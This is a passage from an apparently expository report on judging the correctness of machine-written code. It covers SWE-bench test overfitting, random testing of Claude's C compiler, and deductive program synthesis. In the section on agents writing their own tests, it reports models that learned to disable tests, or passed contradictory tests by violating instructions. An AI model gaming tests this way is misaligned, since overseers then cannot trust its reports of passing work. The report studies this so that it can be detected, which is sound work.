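Most passing patches can be wrong even when tests rarely pass a wrong one, because wrong candidates far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 candidates, of which 5 are correct, and the tests wrongly pass 0.5% of the rest. About 50 wrong candidates pass along with the 5 correct ones, so only about 9% of the passing patches are correct. If better tests wrongly pass only 0.05%, about 5 wrong candidates pass and the correct share rises to about 50%.

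More generally, let c be the share of candidates that are correct and f the share of wrong candidates that pass. If every correct candidate passes, then

share of passing patches that are correct = c / (c + (1 − c) · f).

By the same formula, a better generator can help as much as better tests. With 50 correct candidates in 10,000 instead of 5, the original tests would also give about 50%. Prophet took this approach by learning from past human fixes which kinds of patch tend to be correct, and trying those first. Its first plausible patch was correct for 15 bugs, compared with 11 for SPR, although both tools searched the same candidates. Language models learn from far more human code, which is one reason they do much better than GenProg.

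Searching more widely can produce fewer correct patches. When Long and Rinard gave Prophet its largest set of possible edits, the number of bugs outside PHP with a correct patch in the set rose from 6 to 11, but the number for which Prophet's first plausible patch was correct fell from 5 to 2. The extra candidates took time to test, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the search reached a correct one.

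The same problem arises when a language model makes many attempts at a task and keeps the first that passes. In the example with 5 correct candidates in 10,000, a single attempt has about a 0.5% chance of passing, so the user will almost certainly see it fail and know that the task is unsolved. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. But the first to pass still has only a 9% chance of being correct, so the user will probably get a wrong patch that passes the tests.

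On an easy task the risk is small. If half of a model's attempts are correct, more than 99% of those that pass the same tests are correct. The risk is greatest on tasks the model can barely do, and those are also the tasks where it will make the most attempts. An overseer therefore needs to know how many attempts the model made before one passed.

### Agents that write their own tests

SWE-bench has been the standard measure of this kind of work for language models. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, describe it as 2,294 tasks taken from real bug reports and code changes in 12 Python projects. Earlier repair benchmarks included a test that exposed the bug, but SWE-bench gives the system only the bug report and the code, which is what a developer would have. It then grades the result with hidden tests taken from the project's own fix.

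Many systems write their own reproduction test, which should fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The model then uses this test to choose or improve its patch. If the model misread the bug report, the test can contain the same mistake.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, used 449 tasks to measure how often patches that passed a model-written test failed the hidden evaluation. In each run, the same model wrote both the patch and the test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the model's own test (21.8%) failed the hidden evaluation. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed.

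They then took the patches that had failed the model's own test and let the model revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, 22 more patches passed, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests. The calculation predicts this pattern, because the model had already failed once on these tasks. The model also had more information in this second stage, since it had access to the test its patch needed to pass.

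Hiding the test did not solve the problem. When the models learned only whether their code had passed, 57% to 72% of newly passing patches still failed the hidden evaluation, though each figure rests on fewer than 20 patches. Smith and colleagues' students had also seen only a score. Showing the model the developers' own tests worked much better. With Claude, only 5.8% of the patches that passed those tests broke something else in the project.

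Both models were old by the time the study appeared. Newer models get more of these tasks right on the first attempt, which by itself should lower the share of passing patches that are wrong. But people also give newer models harder tasks, so in practice that share could be higher or lower.

An agent can also pass by exploiting the tests instead of solving the task. Baker and colleagues, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, found that rewarding a model for passing tests during training could teach it to disable the tests. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. Some leading models of that year passed this way in more than half of their attempts at tasks in large code repositories, but rarely on short, self-contained problems.

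GenProg's patches for PHP had interfered with their own grading, even though GenProg had not been trained to produce such patches. In both cases, the code being tested could affect the test results. A sensible precaution is to run the final tests on a clean copy of the project, with test files that the agent cannot change.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that others stop relying on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were hard or faulty.

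OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. It reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the sample was sound. Models had also seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

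Other audits found the opposite fault, where tests passed code they should have rejected. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) brings together 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. In one of these studies (PatchDiff), Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of each project's tests on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found 68 faulty patches. They also generated inputs that made 260 patches behave differently from the developers' fixes, and 215 of those patches had passed all of their project's tests.

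A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, usually because nobody had said what the software should do in that case. Experienced developers also disagree about whether patches are correct. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one, and all five agreed on only 118.

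The software that processes test results has also failed again. The UTBoost study found that correcting the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs was enough to change the recorded result for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### The cost of stricter tests

Another project, SWE-ABS, tried to remedy this by adding tests for all 500 tasks. Its stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about one in five. But before the main evaluation, the team found that its new tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the developers' fixes. A patch could have solved the problem properly and still failed, so the team had to revise or remove those tests.

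The calculation above assumed that every correct patch passes. Suppose instead that the stricter tests, which let through only 5 wrong candidates, also reject 4 of the 5 correct ones. Then about 6 patches pass, of which 1 is correct. The share of correct patches is about 17%, still better than 9%, but most of the correct patches are lost. Wu and colleagues report a real filter of this kind, which used generated tests to select patches. Of the patches it kept, 47.8% passed the benchmark, but it discarded four-fifths of the patches that would have passed.

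Generated tests can also preserve the bug. If a tool creates tests by recording what the current program does, some of them will fail once the bug is fixed. And an agent that trains or searches against tests tied to one particular solution has an incentive to guess that solution's incidental details. Judging a new test suite by how many patches it rejects is therefore misleading unless someone also checks that it accepts several different programs known to be correct.

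The benchmark SWEPatchTest does this with pools of candidate patches. The best test generator in its main comparison wrote tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks. The tests also classified every other candidate patch correctly in only 9% of tasks. The labels for those candidates came from the original benchmarks' tests, so some labels may be wrong too.

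### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

The people who run a project want more from a change than passing tests. They may object that it breaks other people's code, gives unhelpful error messages or leaves files open. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned such objections from real code reviews into tests, building 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task has one test for the bug and another for the reviewer's demand. In one task, the agent has to make a program report an error when it meets an unsupported type of data, and the reviewer wants the error message to name the type.

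The agents received these demands in writing, but 221 (34%) of the 644 patches that fixed the bug still failed the second test. GPT-5.5, the best of the four models, failed it in 67 of 227 cases (29.5%). When He and colleagues left the demand out of the instructions, about 45% of GPT-5.5's working patches violated it. Stating a requirement helped, but agents still overlooked it often enough that somebody has to check their patches.

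These demands were also the easier kind, because He and colleagues chose only ones that a test could check. Whether code is readable or fits a project's design usually takes a person to decide. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench to judge agents' changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have declined roughly half of them.

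### A record of the evidence for one patch

Terms such as "resolved" and "correct" can mean anything from one passing test to a maintainer's approval. Wu and colleagues propose that researchers and developers keep a record for each decision about a patch, with five parts:

- Test provenance and exposure: who wrote the tests and when, and what the generator saw of them. If the generator learned only whether it had passed, the test still counts as visible.
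- Behavioural scope: which inputs and behaviours the tests cover.
- Oracle basis and dependence: where the expected answers came from, and whether their source also influenced the patch.
- Execution integrity: which tests actually ran, on which versions, and what happened to errors, skipped tests and timeouts.
- Label adjudication: who decided that the patch was right or wrong, by what rule, and what remained uncertain.

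The record does not combine its parts into a score, because strong evidence on one part does not make up for a weakness in another. For instance, a thousand more test inputs do not help if the expected answers are wrong. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether two people would fill in the record the same way, or whether it improves decisions.

Ahmed and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django has administration pages that display stored data. A user reported that these pages showed JSON data in read-only fields with single quotation marks instead of double, so {"foo": "bar"} appeared as {'foo': 'bar'}. The system wrote a patch and a test. The patch failed the test, and the model revised it until it passed. The revised patch converts the value to JSON and displays the marker for an empty field if the conversion fails.

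| Part of the record | Entry for the revised Django patch |
|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | A model wrote the test from the bug report and the old code. The test guided the revision, so it is not independent evidence. |
| Behavioural scope | One simple value, {"foo": "bar"}. No lists, nested values or values that JSON cannot represent. |
| Oracle basis and dependence | The expected output came from the model's reading of the report. The same model wrote the patch. |
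| Execution integrity | The test passed on the revised code. Still to record: software versions, the exact command, skipped tests and repeated runs. |
| Label adjudication | The benchmark counts the patch as a failure because it fails the hidden test. No person has ruled on it separately. |

The patch looks finished if you consider only the visible test. The second row shows what to check next, and the developers' hidden test checks it. One of that test's cases is a value that Python can store but JSON cannot represent. The test requires the page to show that value in Python's notation, but the patch shows the field as empty.

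The last row leaves open whether this is a bug or a valid alternative. The sentences that Ahmed and colleagues quote from the report do not mention such values. But an administrator who sees an empty field may conclude that the data is missing, which is a good reason to treat the hidden test as correct. A maintainer could settle this by deciding what the page should show and adding a test for it.

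## Testing compilers at random: GCC, CompCert and Claude's C compiler

A fixed test suite contains the same inputs every time, so a generator can learn to pass it without getting much else right. Compiler researchers avoid this by using a tool that writes new test programs at random, as many as there is time to run, and comparing the results with those from other compilers. They have now used this method on compilers written by people, on one that comes with a mathematical proof, and on several written by language models.

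### How Csmith works

Differential testing is the name for comparing implementations in this way. For a compiler, the input is a program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, a tool they built at the University of Utah to test compilers for the language C:

1. Csmith writes a random C program. In their trials, programs of about 81 kilobytes exposed the most distinct crashes.
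2. A script compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several settings.
3. The script runs each compiled version. Each one prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of the program's variables.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the majority usually shows which.

The hard part is writing the program. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. A compiler may do anything with a program that has any of these, so a disagreement between compilers would not prove that one of them has a bug. In 52 other situations the standard lets the compiler choose, for example which argument of a function to evaluate first.

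Csmith therefore checks each fragment of code before adding it. It works out which variables each pointer could refer to and discards the fragment if it might be unsafe. It also wraps arithmetic in small functions that check for overflow at run time. About a tenth of the programs never finish, so a time limit stops them.

The drawback of these precautions is that the overflow tests can hide patterns that a compiler would otherwise try to speed up. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a later generator from the same research group that avoids these tests by tracking the exact value of each variable as it writes the code. If an operation would be undefined, YARPGen replaces it with a similar one that is safe. For example, it writes +x instead of −x when x is the most negative number its type can hold, since that number has no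 positive counterpart.

### Bugs in compilers written by people

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compiler projects. Every compiler they tested, including five commercial products, crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. Each of the commercial compilers failed within a few hours.

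Most of the GCC bugs were in the optimiser, the part that rewrites a program to make it faster. An optimisation is usually valid only under some condition, and the most common mistake was testing that condition incorrectly. For example, LLVM had a rule that reduced "x equals one constant, or x is less than another" to the second test alone, which is safe when the first constant is smaller. LLVM compared 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a very large number, so it wrongly reduced "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3".

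The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs. The random programs mostly ran the same lines of compiler code as those suites, but in new combinations. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to GCC's test suite, the share of GCC's lines executed rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. An overseer who judges an agent's tests by how many lines they execute could miss the same kind of bug.

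Programmers disagree about whether such bugs matter. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe one camp that regards any miscompilation as a ticking bomb, and another that doubts whether bugs found with random programs are worth fixing. Yang and colleagues had some evidence for the first view. Application developers independently ran into at least eight of the wrong-code bugs that Yang's team had reported, and GCC's developers classed 25 of the reported GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release.

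### What CompCert proves

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed together with a machine-checked proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, state the guarantee, which in symbols is roughly:

CompCert compiles source program S to assembly program A, and S executes no undefined behaviour ⟹ A has the same observable behaviour as S.

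The compiler translates a program from one representation to another in a series of passes, and the proof shows that the verified passes preserve the program's meaning. The compiler may still refuse to compile a program, and the guarantee doesn't cover code that overflows a signed integer.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They found six cases where it silently produced wrong code because of errors in its unverified front end, which reads the C source. In one case, the compiled code evaluated −1 ≤ (1 && x) as false, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1 and the comparison is therefore true. Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

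Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which is too small to hold it, because the model left out the field's size limit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine instructions, rejected the instruction, so CompCert did not produce a wrong program.

Csmith found optimiser bugs in every other compiler in the study, but none in CompCert. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. This is unusually good evidence for CompCert's proof, because the testers had no stake in it and had found bugs in all the others.

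The unproved parts of CompCert are still substantial. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists them: the logic of the proof checker, the tools that turn the verified compiler into a running program, the formal definition of C, parts of the front end, a late step that expands some instructions, and the conventions for calling code from another compiler. Engineers who rely on CompCert must manage these risks themselves. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the platform's developers use CompCert for nuclear safety software and strictly avoid any extension that the proof does not cover.

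### How Claude's C compiler came about

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, Carlini describes running 16 agents of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 at once on a shared code repository. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and took another task. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in usage fees, the agents had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines in Rust. They had no internet access.

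Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and did not work on the code with the agents. The agents started with existing compiler test suites. Once the compiler passed 99% of those tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents, because they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the error was in at least one of the files from Claude's compiler, and the script could narrow the search by recompiling some of them with GCC. Different agents could then work on different files. But the script could only detect errors that stopped the kernel from working.

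The finished compiler could build a bootable Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game *Doom*. Carlini was open about its limits:

- On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode. The code that Claude's compiler produced for this was more than 60 kilobytes long, and Linux allows 32, so the compiler called GCC for that part.
- The assembler and linker, which produce the final executable file, were still unreliable, and the demonstration used GCC's.
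- With every optimisation switched on, the compiled programs ran less efficiently than GCC's with none.
- By the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked.

The project's README, reproduced in *claudes c compiler*, advises against using the code and adds, "None of it has been validated for correctness."

### Random tests of Claude's compiler

Someone soon tested Claude's compiler with the Utah group's tools and posted the results on the project's GitHub page. The compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. John Regehr (2026), who helped create both tools, then ran YARPGen until it generated a program that the compiler miscompiled. He used another tool to cut that program down to a few lines, then asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to repair the compiler and add a test for the bug.

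One of the reduced programs divides 3,357,492,005, stored as an unsigned 32-bit integer, by 3. The right answer is 1,119,164,001, ignoring the remainder. Read as a signed integer, the same 32 bits that store the original number mean −937,475,291. Many of the bugs were similar confusions between signed and unsigned numbers. One repair, for example, corrected a shortcut for division that treated many unsigned values as if they were small enough to fit in a signed integer. Regehr called these bugs mistakes one would expect from somebody who had not read the C standard closely, and could not remember ever finding one like them in GCC.

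After 11 repairs, Regehr ran about 200,000 YARPGen programs overnight and found no miscompilations. He then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs and again found none. The Csmith run is the better evidence, because Codex had worked only from failures that YARPGen found. If its repairs had handled only the programs it was shown, as many of GenProg's patches did, Csmith should still have found errors.

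Regehr still had to supervise. One reduced program contained undefined behaviour, so the compiler had no right answer to produce. Codex went badly wrong trying to fix the supposed bug, and Regehr threw the work away. Regehr did not read the successful repairs closely enough to judge their quality beyond whether they passed the tests.

### What the numbers allow

A sample of 101 programs is small. If each random program has the same chance of exposing a miscompilation, 14 failures in 101 give an estimate of 13.9% for that chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22%. For YARPGen, 5 failures in 101 give 5.0%, with an interval of about 2% to 11%.

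Even with no failures in 101 programs, the true failure rate could have been about 3%, or one program in 34. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n programs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. With no failures in 200,000 programs, the limit falls to about 0.0015%, or one in 67,000.

The table shows these figures alongside some from the 2011 study, in which Yang and colleagues compiled a million Csmith programs with older and newer compiler versions.

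| Compiler | Random programs | Share miscompiled |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM 2.4 | 1,000,000 (Csmith) | 7.5% |
| LLVM 2.8 | 1,000,000 (Csmith) | 0.0002% |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 1,000,000 (Csmith) | 0.0054% |
| Claude's, before repairs | 101 (Csmith) | 13.9% (8% to 22%) |
| Claude's, before repairs | 101 (YARPGen) | 5.0% (2% to 11%) |
| Claude's, after 11 repairs | about 200,000 with each tool | none (limit 0.0015%) |

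LLVM 2.4, which people wrote and released, did nearly as badly as Claude's compiler did before the repairs. At GCC 4.5.0's failure rate, 200,000 programs would produce about 11 failures, and Claude's repaired compiler had none.

That does not make Claude's compiler better than GCC 4.5.0. Yang and colleagues compiled each program at five levels of optimisation, and most bugs in mature compilers are in the optimiser. In Regehr's judgement, Claude's compiler does not really optimise, so it has much less code in which random programs could trigger bugs.

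The limit of 0.0015% also applies only to the kind of program these tools write. Csmith leaves out text strings, floating-point numbers and recursion, among other things. Livinskii and colleagues point out that any random generator eventually stops finding bugs in a given compiler, because the programs it writes tend not to reach some of the compiler's code. A different generator can then find more. YARPGen found 83 new bugs in GCC and 62 in LLVM after both compilers had been tested with Csmith for years. RISE, an open-source software project, now runs both tools against GCC continuously, which also covers newly added code.

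Comparing compilers also relies on them not sharing a mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program, and suggested that this was because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. An AI-written compiler may be less independent of the compilers its model learned from.

### Taking away the freedom to do badly

Regehr (2026) generalizes from this in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, arguing that a coding agent that has the option of doing something poorly cannot be trusted to do it well, so its supervisor should remove the option. The supervisor can do this with executable oracles, which are programs that automatically judge some quality of the agent's work. Csmith is a much stronger oracle than a single test, which is a weak one, because Csmith can generate a vast number of tests.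 Regehr counted 34 miscompilation bugs in Claude's compiler (the earlier article lists 11 repairs) and thought the compiler would have had none of them if the agents had been running Csmith and YARPGen all along.

A later project came close to testing this. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a C compiler called jcc, also in Rust, with Csmith among the tests. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, and spent $44.38 on about 220,000 lines of code. In the first check on 100 Csmith programs, 61 passed, 29 did not compile, 6 gave wrong results and 4 timed out. After repairs, 93 passed and the other 7 timed out under both jcc and the reference compiler, Clang.

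This partly supports Regehr. The agents removed every miscompilation that Csmith had exposed. But Huang and colleagues checked the repairs on the same 100 programs, so the result does not show how jcc would do on new ones. Even if the 93 had been new programs, a clean result would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

A single oracle can also push an agent towards a useless answer. Regehr's best example is writing transfer functions, the rules by which a compiler works out facts about a result, such as which of its bits must be zero. A rule that reports no facts is always sound, because it never reports anything false, while a rule that reports a great deal is precise but may be wrong. Given one tool to check soundness and another to measure precision, Codex wrote better rules than Regehr had seen in LLVM or from the Utah group's own non-AI methods. Regehr had set no limit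 on the length of the code, and some of the rules were very long.

The speed of the code produced by Claude's compiler would also have been easy to measure. Regehr suggests counting the instructions a compiled program executes and comparing the total with GCC's. Nobody gave the agents such a measure, and the compiler's elaborate optimisation passes made little difference to its output.

Reading the source turned up other faults of this kind. For Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Derek Jones, who used to write commercial compilers, spent a few hours with the code and found it surprisingly well organised. But the compiler accepted many programs that the C standard requires it to reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. Csmith could not have exposed this, because it generates only valid programs. Jones also found code for a standard optimisation,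 which avoids computing the same expression twice, but saw no sign of the optimisation in the compiled programs he examined. Both faults have an obvious test for correct behaviour, and a free collection of tests already covers the standard's rules for rejecting programs.

Other qualities have no good oracle. Regehr lists a program's architecture, maintainability, duplicated code, needless complexity and the polish of its user interface. When Regehr asked an agent for an addition to LLVM, it also wrote an elaborate mechanism to coordinate parallel tasks, though LLVM did not run any in parallel. Random testing finds some security vulnerabilities but can miss the misuse of an encryption library. Regehr concluded that the agents of early 2026 were generally unsuitable for work where these qualities matter.

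Chris Lattner, who built Clang, reviewed the design of Claude's compiler by reading it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compares it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. Its structure resembles LLVM's, and Lattner saw nothing new in it. Several design choices seemed meant to pass the tests rather than to handle C in general. A summary of the review, also titled *The Claude C compiler* (2026), lists as flaws a toy code generator, a weak parser and hard-coded headers (the files that tell a C program which library functions exist). Lattner considered the hard-coded headers the most serious flaw and expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite.

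Regehr's repairs two weeks later showed that Lattner had been too pessimistic about the programs that Csmith and YARPGen generate. But neither tool was designed to test how a compiler handles unfamiliar headers, so Lattner may still be right about other programs. Noticing the problem required an experienced reader.

Even where an oracle is available, someone has to think of using it. A supervisor who wanted to leave an agent no freedom to do badly would have to list every quality that matters, and that list would be very close to the complete requirement that Rich and Waters thought nobody could write.

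### Random tests of an AI-written compiler with proofs

Axon, the compiler that Claude Code wrote for Rinard along with proofs of its correctness, has far fewer unchecked parts. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) aimed random tests mainly at what the proofs leave out. In one set of tests, a script generated random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions and compared the results computed from Axon's formal model of the processor with those from a real processor.

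Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. A coding agent then made five repairs, at a cost of about $19, and the next 4,600 sequences passed. One defect closely resembled CompCert's problem with the PowerPC. Axon printed comparisons with numbers too large for the instruction's field, and the assembler rejected them.

Another error was in the model itself, which compared floating-point numbers by reading their bits as integers. This puts negative numbers in the wrong order. The proof checker had still accepted Axon's proofs, because they were about the model. To fix the error, the agent changed the model, the routine that prints assembly code and 24 lines of proof. It also reworded an axiom, a statement that the proofs take for granted. A proof checker cannot check whether an axiom is true of the real machine, so a person should read any change to one.

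Rinard found no sign that the agent had tailored Axon or the repairs to particular tests. Random source programs revealed an error in one of the optimisations, but a checker that had been proved correct had already rejected that optimisation's output. Rinard did not compile random programs and compare what they printed with another compiler's results, because the proofs should rule out wrong code from the verified parts. Yang and colleagues ran that test on CompCert, which is partly why people believe CompCert's proof.

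### Why people stopped reading compiler output

Lattner remarks that early programmers managed the hardware directly and later generations learned to trust compilers. They did so even though compilers still had hundreds of bugs. Yang and colleagues note that some software companies switch off the optimiser for a file or two when it causes trouble. This trust was reasonable for several reasons, only some of which apply to language models.

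The C standard defines what a valid program means almost exactly, so when GCC and LLVM produce different results for one, developers can usually tell which compiler is wrong and fix it. Requests in English have no such standard. Two models can write programs that behave differently but both satisfy the request, so a difference between the programs may show only that the request was vague.

A given version of a compiler normally produces the same output from the same source code and settings, so a million tests are also evidence about how it will compile the next program. When a language model writes the code, most of the evidence from testing applies only to the program tested, because the same prompt can produce a different program next time.

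Compiler bugs also mostly stay fixed. When one user reports a bug, the developers change a few lines and add a test, and everybody benefits. A model's developers can't fix a mistake by editing a few lines. They can retrain the model, but that may alter its behaviour on other tasks. Compilers can also get worse between versions. LLVM's rate of wrong code, as measured with Csmith, rose from 0.9% in version 2.3 to 7.5% in version 2.4, then fell to 0.2% by version 2.5.

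Finally, C programmers keep their source code and treat the assembly code as disposable, so nobody needs to understand it. Most teams that use coding agents instead keep the generated code and build on it. They would be closer to the C programmer's position if they regenerated all the code from an up-to-date specification.

Language models, like compilers, benefit from very wide use. They can also produce software that people can test as thoroughly as any compiler, such as Claude's C compiler. It outputs assembly code, and anyone can compare the behaviour of that code with GCC's without reading it. But anyone who wants to add a feature to the compiler has to understand its Rust source, or leave the job to an agent and run all the tests again. Carlini's agents were often breaking old features by the time they stopped.

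## Programs derived from proofs: deductive synthesis and vericoding

Random tests can miss a bug that a proof would rule out, so researchers have long tried to generate programs that come with proofs. In deductive synthesis, the machine proves that a suitable output exists for every input, and the proof shows how to compute it. In vericoding, a newer method, a language model writes the code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the result.

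### Getting a program out of a proof

Manna and Waldinger (1980), in *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis*, treated writing a program as proving a theorem. Their specifications have the form

f(a) ⇐ find z such that R(a, z), where P(a).

Here P is the precondition and R the postcondition. For the whole-number square root of n, P requires n to be an integer that is not negative, and R requires z to be an integer with z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². This defines the answer without any hint of how to calculate it. The theorem to prove is

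for every a, if P(a), then there is some z such that R(a, z).

To yield a program, a proof has to be constructive. Manna and Waldinger (1992), in *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, explain that such a proof must indicate a way of computing the output, and that this method becomes the basis of the program. By contrast, a mathematician could prove that every finite list of numbers has a largest element by assuming that some list has none and deriving a contradiction, without showing how to find the element.

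Systems from 1969 used theorem provers to write programs, but they had trouble producing loops because they could not easily represent mathematical induction. By the late 1970s, newer provers could do induction but no longer proved that something exists, and most synthesis systems had replaced theorem proving with rules for rewriting the specification. Manna and Waldinger combined these techniques. In their method, a proof by induction yields a recursive program, which calls itself on a smaller input at the point where the proof relies on the smaller case.

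The method keeps a table of goals. Each goal has an output, a piece of program that would give a correct answer if the goal were true. Logical rules add new rows to the table. When a row's goal is "true" and its output uses only operations the programming language provides, that output is the finished program.

### The larger of two numbers

Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The result z must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.

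| Row | Goal | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z ≥ a and z ≥ b and (z = a or z = b) | z |
| 2 | z ≥ a and z ≥ b and z = a | z |
| 3 | z ≥ a and z ≥ b and z = b | z |
| 4 | a ≥ b | a |
| 5 | b ≥ a | b |
| 6 | not (a ≥ b) | b |
| 7 | true | if a ≥ b then a else b |

Row 1 is the specification, and its output is still unknown. Proving either side of the "or" is enough, so the prover splits the goal into rows 2 and 3. In row 2 it replaces z with a. Two of the three conditions become a ≥ a and a = a, which are always true, so only a ≥ b remains (row 4). The same steps with b turn row 3 into row 5.

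The prover can also use the fact that, for any two numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other. If a ≥ b is false, b ≥ a must be true, so proving row 6 is enough to prove row 5. Row 4 requires a ≥ b to be true, and row 6 requires it to be false. One of these conditions always holds, so the prover can combine the two rows into row 7, where the choice between them becomes the program's "if".

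Nobody has to check this program against its specification afterwards, because each step preserved the relation between the output and the goal. But the derivation relies on all three conditions. Without the requirement that z equal a or b, a prover could correctly show that |a| + |b| satisfies the other two, and the program would return 15 as the larger of 7 and 8.

Manna and Waldinger had not implemented the method when they described it, and they left open how a machine should choose which rule to apply next. In a longer derivation, many rules apply to many rows, and most of the resulting rows do not contribute to the finished proof.

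### KIDS and its users

Douglas Smith of the Kestrel Institute let the user make the main choices in his Kestrel Interactive Development System, described in *KIDS* (Smith, 1990). The user starts by writing a domain theory, which contains the definitions of the subject and the laws for reasoning about them. The user then states the problem, picks a general kind of algorithm, such as divide-and-conquer, from a menu, and selects parts of the resulting program to improve. KIDS works out the details using a library of more than 500 inference rules, and every change preserves the program's correctness.

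Smith's main example is placing k queens on a k × k chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The first algorithm KIDS produced was correct but took about an hour to find all 92 solutions for eight queens. The user then had KIDS simplify the program, make it keep a running record of the occupied rows and diagonals, and store that record compactly. The final version took less than a second. The derivation took about 15 minutes and 16 decisions by the user, not counting time spent on the domain theory.

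By 1996, researchers had used KIDS to derive more than 70 algorithms. Smith and Green (1996), in *Toward Practical Applications of Software Synthesis*, describe the most practical of them, which scheduled military transport. One scheduler handled about 10,000 movement records in one to three minutes. Smith and Green estimated that it was about 25 times faster than one operational system and over 250 times faster than another. They had no direct access to either system, so they relied on reported times. The systems also did not all handle the same constraints. Smith and Green attribute the speed partly to conditions that KIDS derived from the specification. These conditions ruled out unworkable schedules so early that the search never had to backtrack on many of the test problems.

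A second scheduler planned flights for the US Air Force in the Pacific. After Hurricane Iniki in 1992, planners in Hawaii had spent hours sketching the relief flights on two sheets of legal paper. The new scheduler processed the same data in a few seconds on a laptop. But to get schedules that people could fly, the researchers repeatedly questioned the users, extended the domain theory, generated new code and watched the users try it, a process that Smith and Green found slow but essential.

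The data could also make a specification impossible to satisfy. One set of transport requirements included 29 items that were due before they were available. The scheduler postponed these deadlines as little as possible, which was sensible, but somebody had to decide that late delivery was better than no schedule.

Smith acknowledged several limits on the scope of KIDS. General-purpose deduction runs into a combinatorial explosion, so KIDS used it only for short arguments in tightly limited settings. Its rule library was incomplete, and every new subject needed its own domain theory. The approach is also most useful when a short specification describes an intricate program, as in the queens problem. The specification for a report generator, by contrast, may contain nearly as much detail as the program. Smith hoped to use KIDS to develop KIDS itself, but the system did not yet have enough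 general programming knowledge. Kestrel Institute's *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project* lists the system as active until 2001.

### Letting a language model guess

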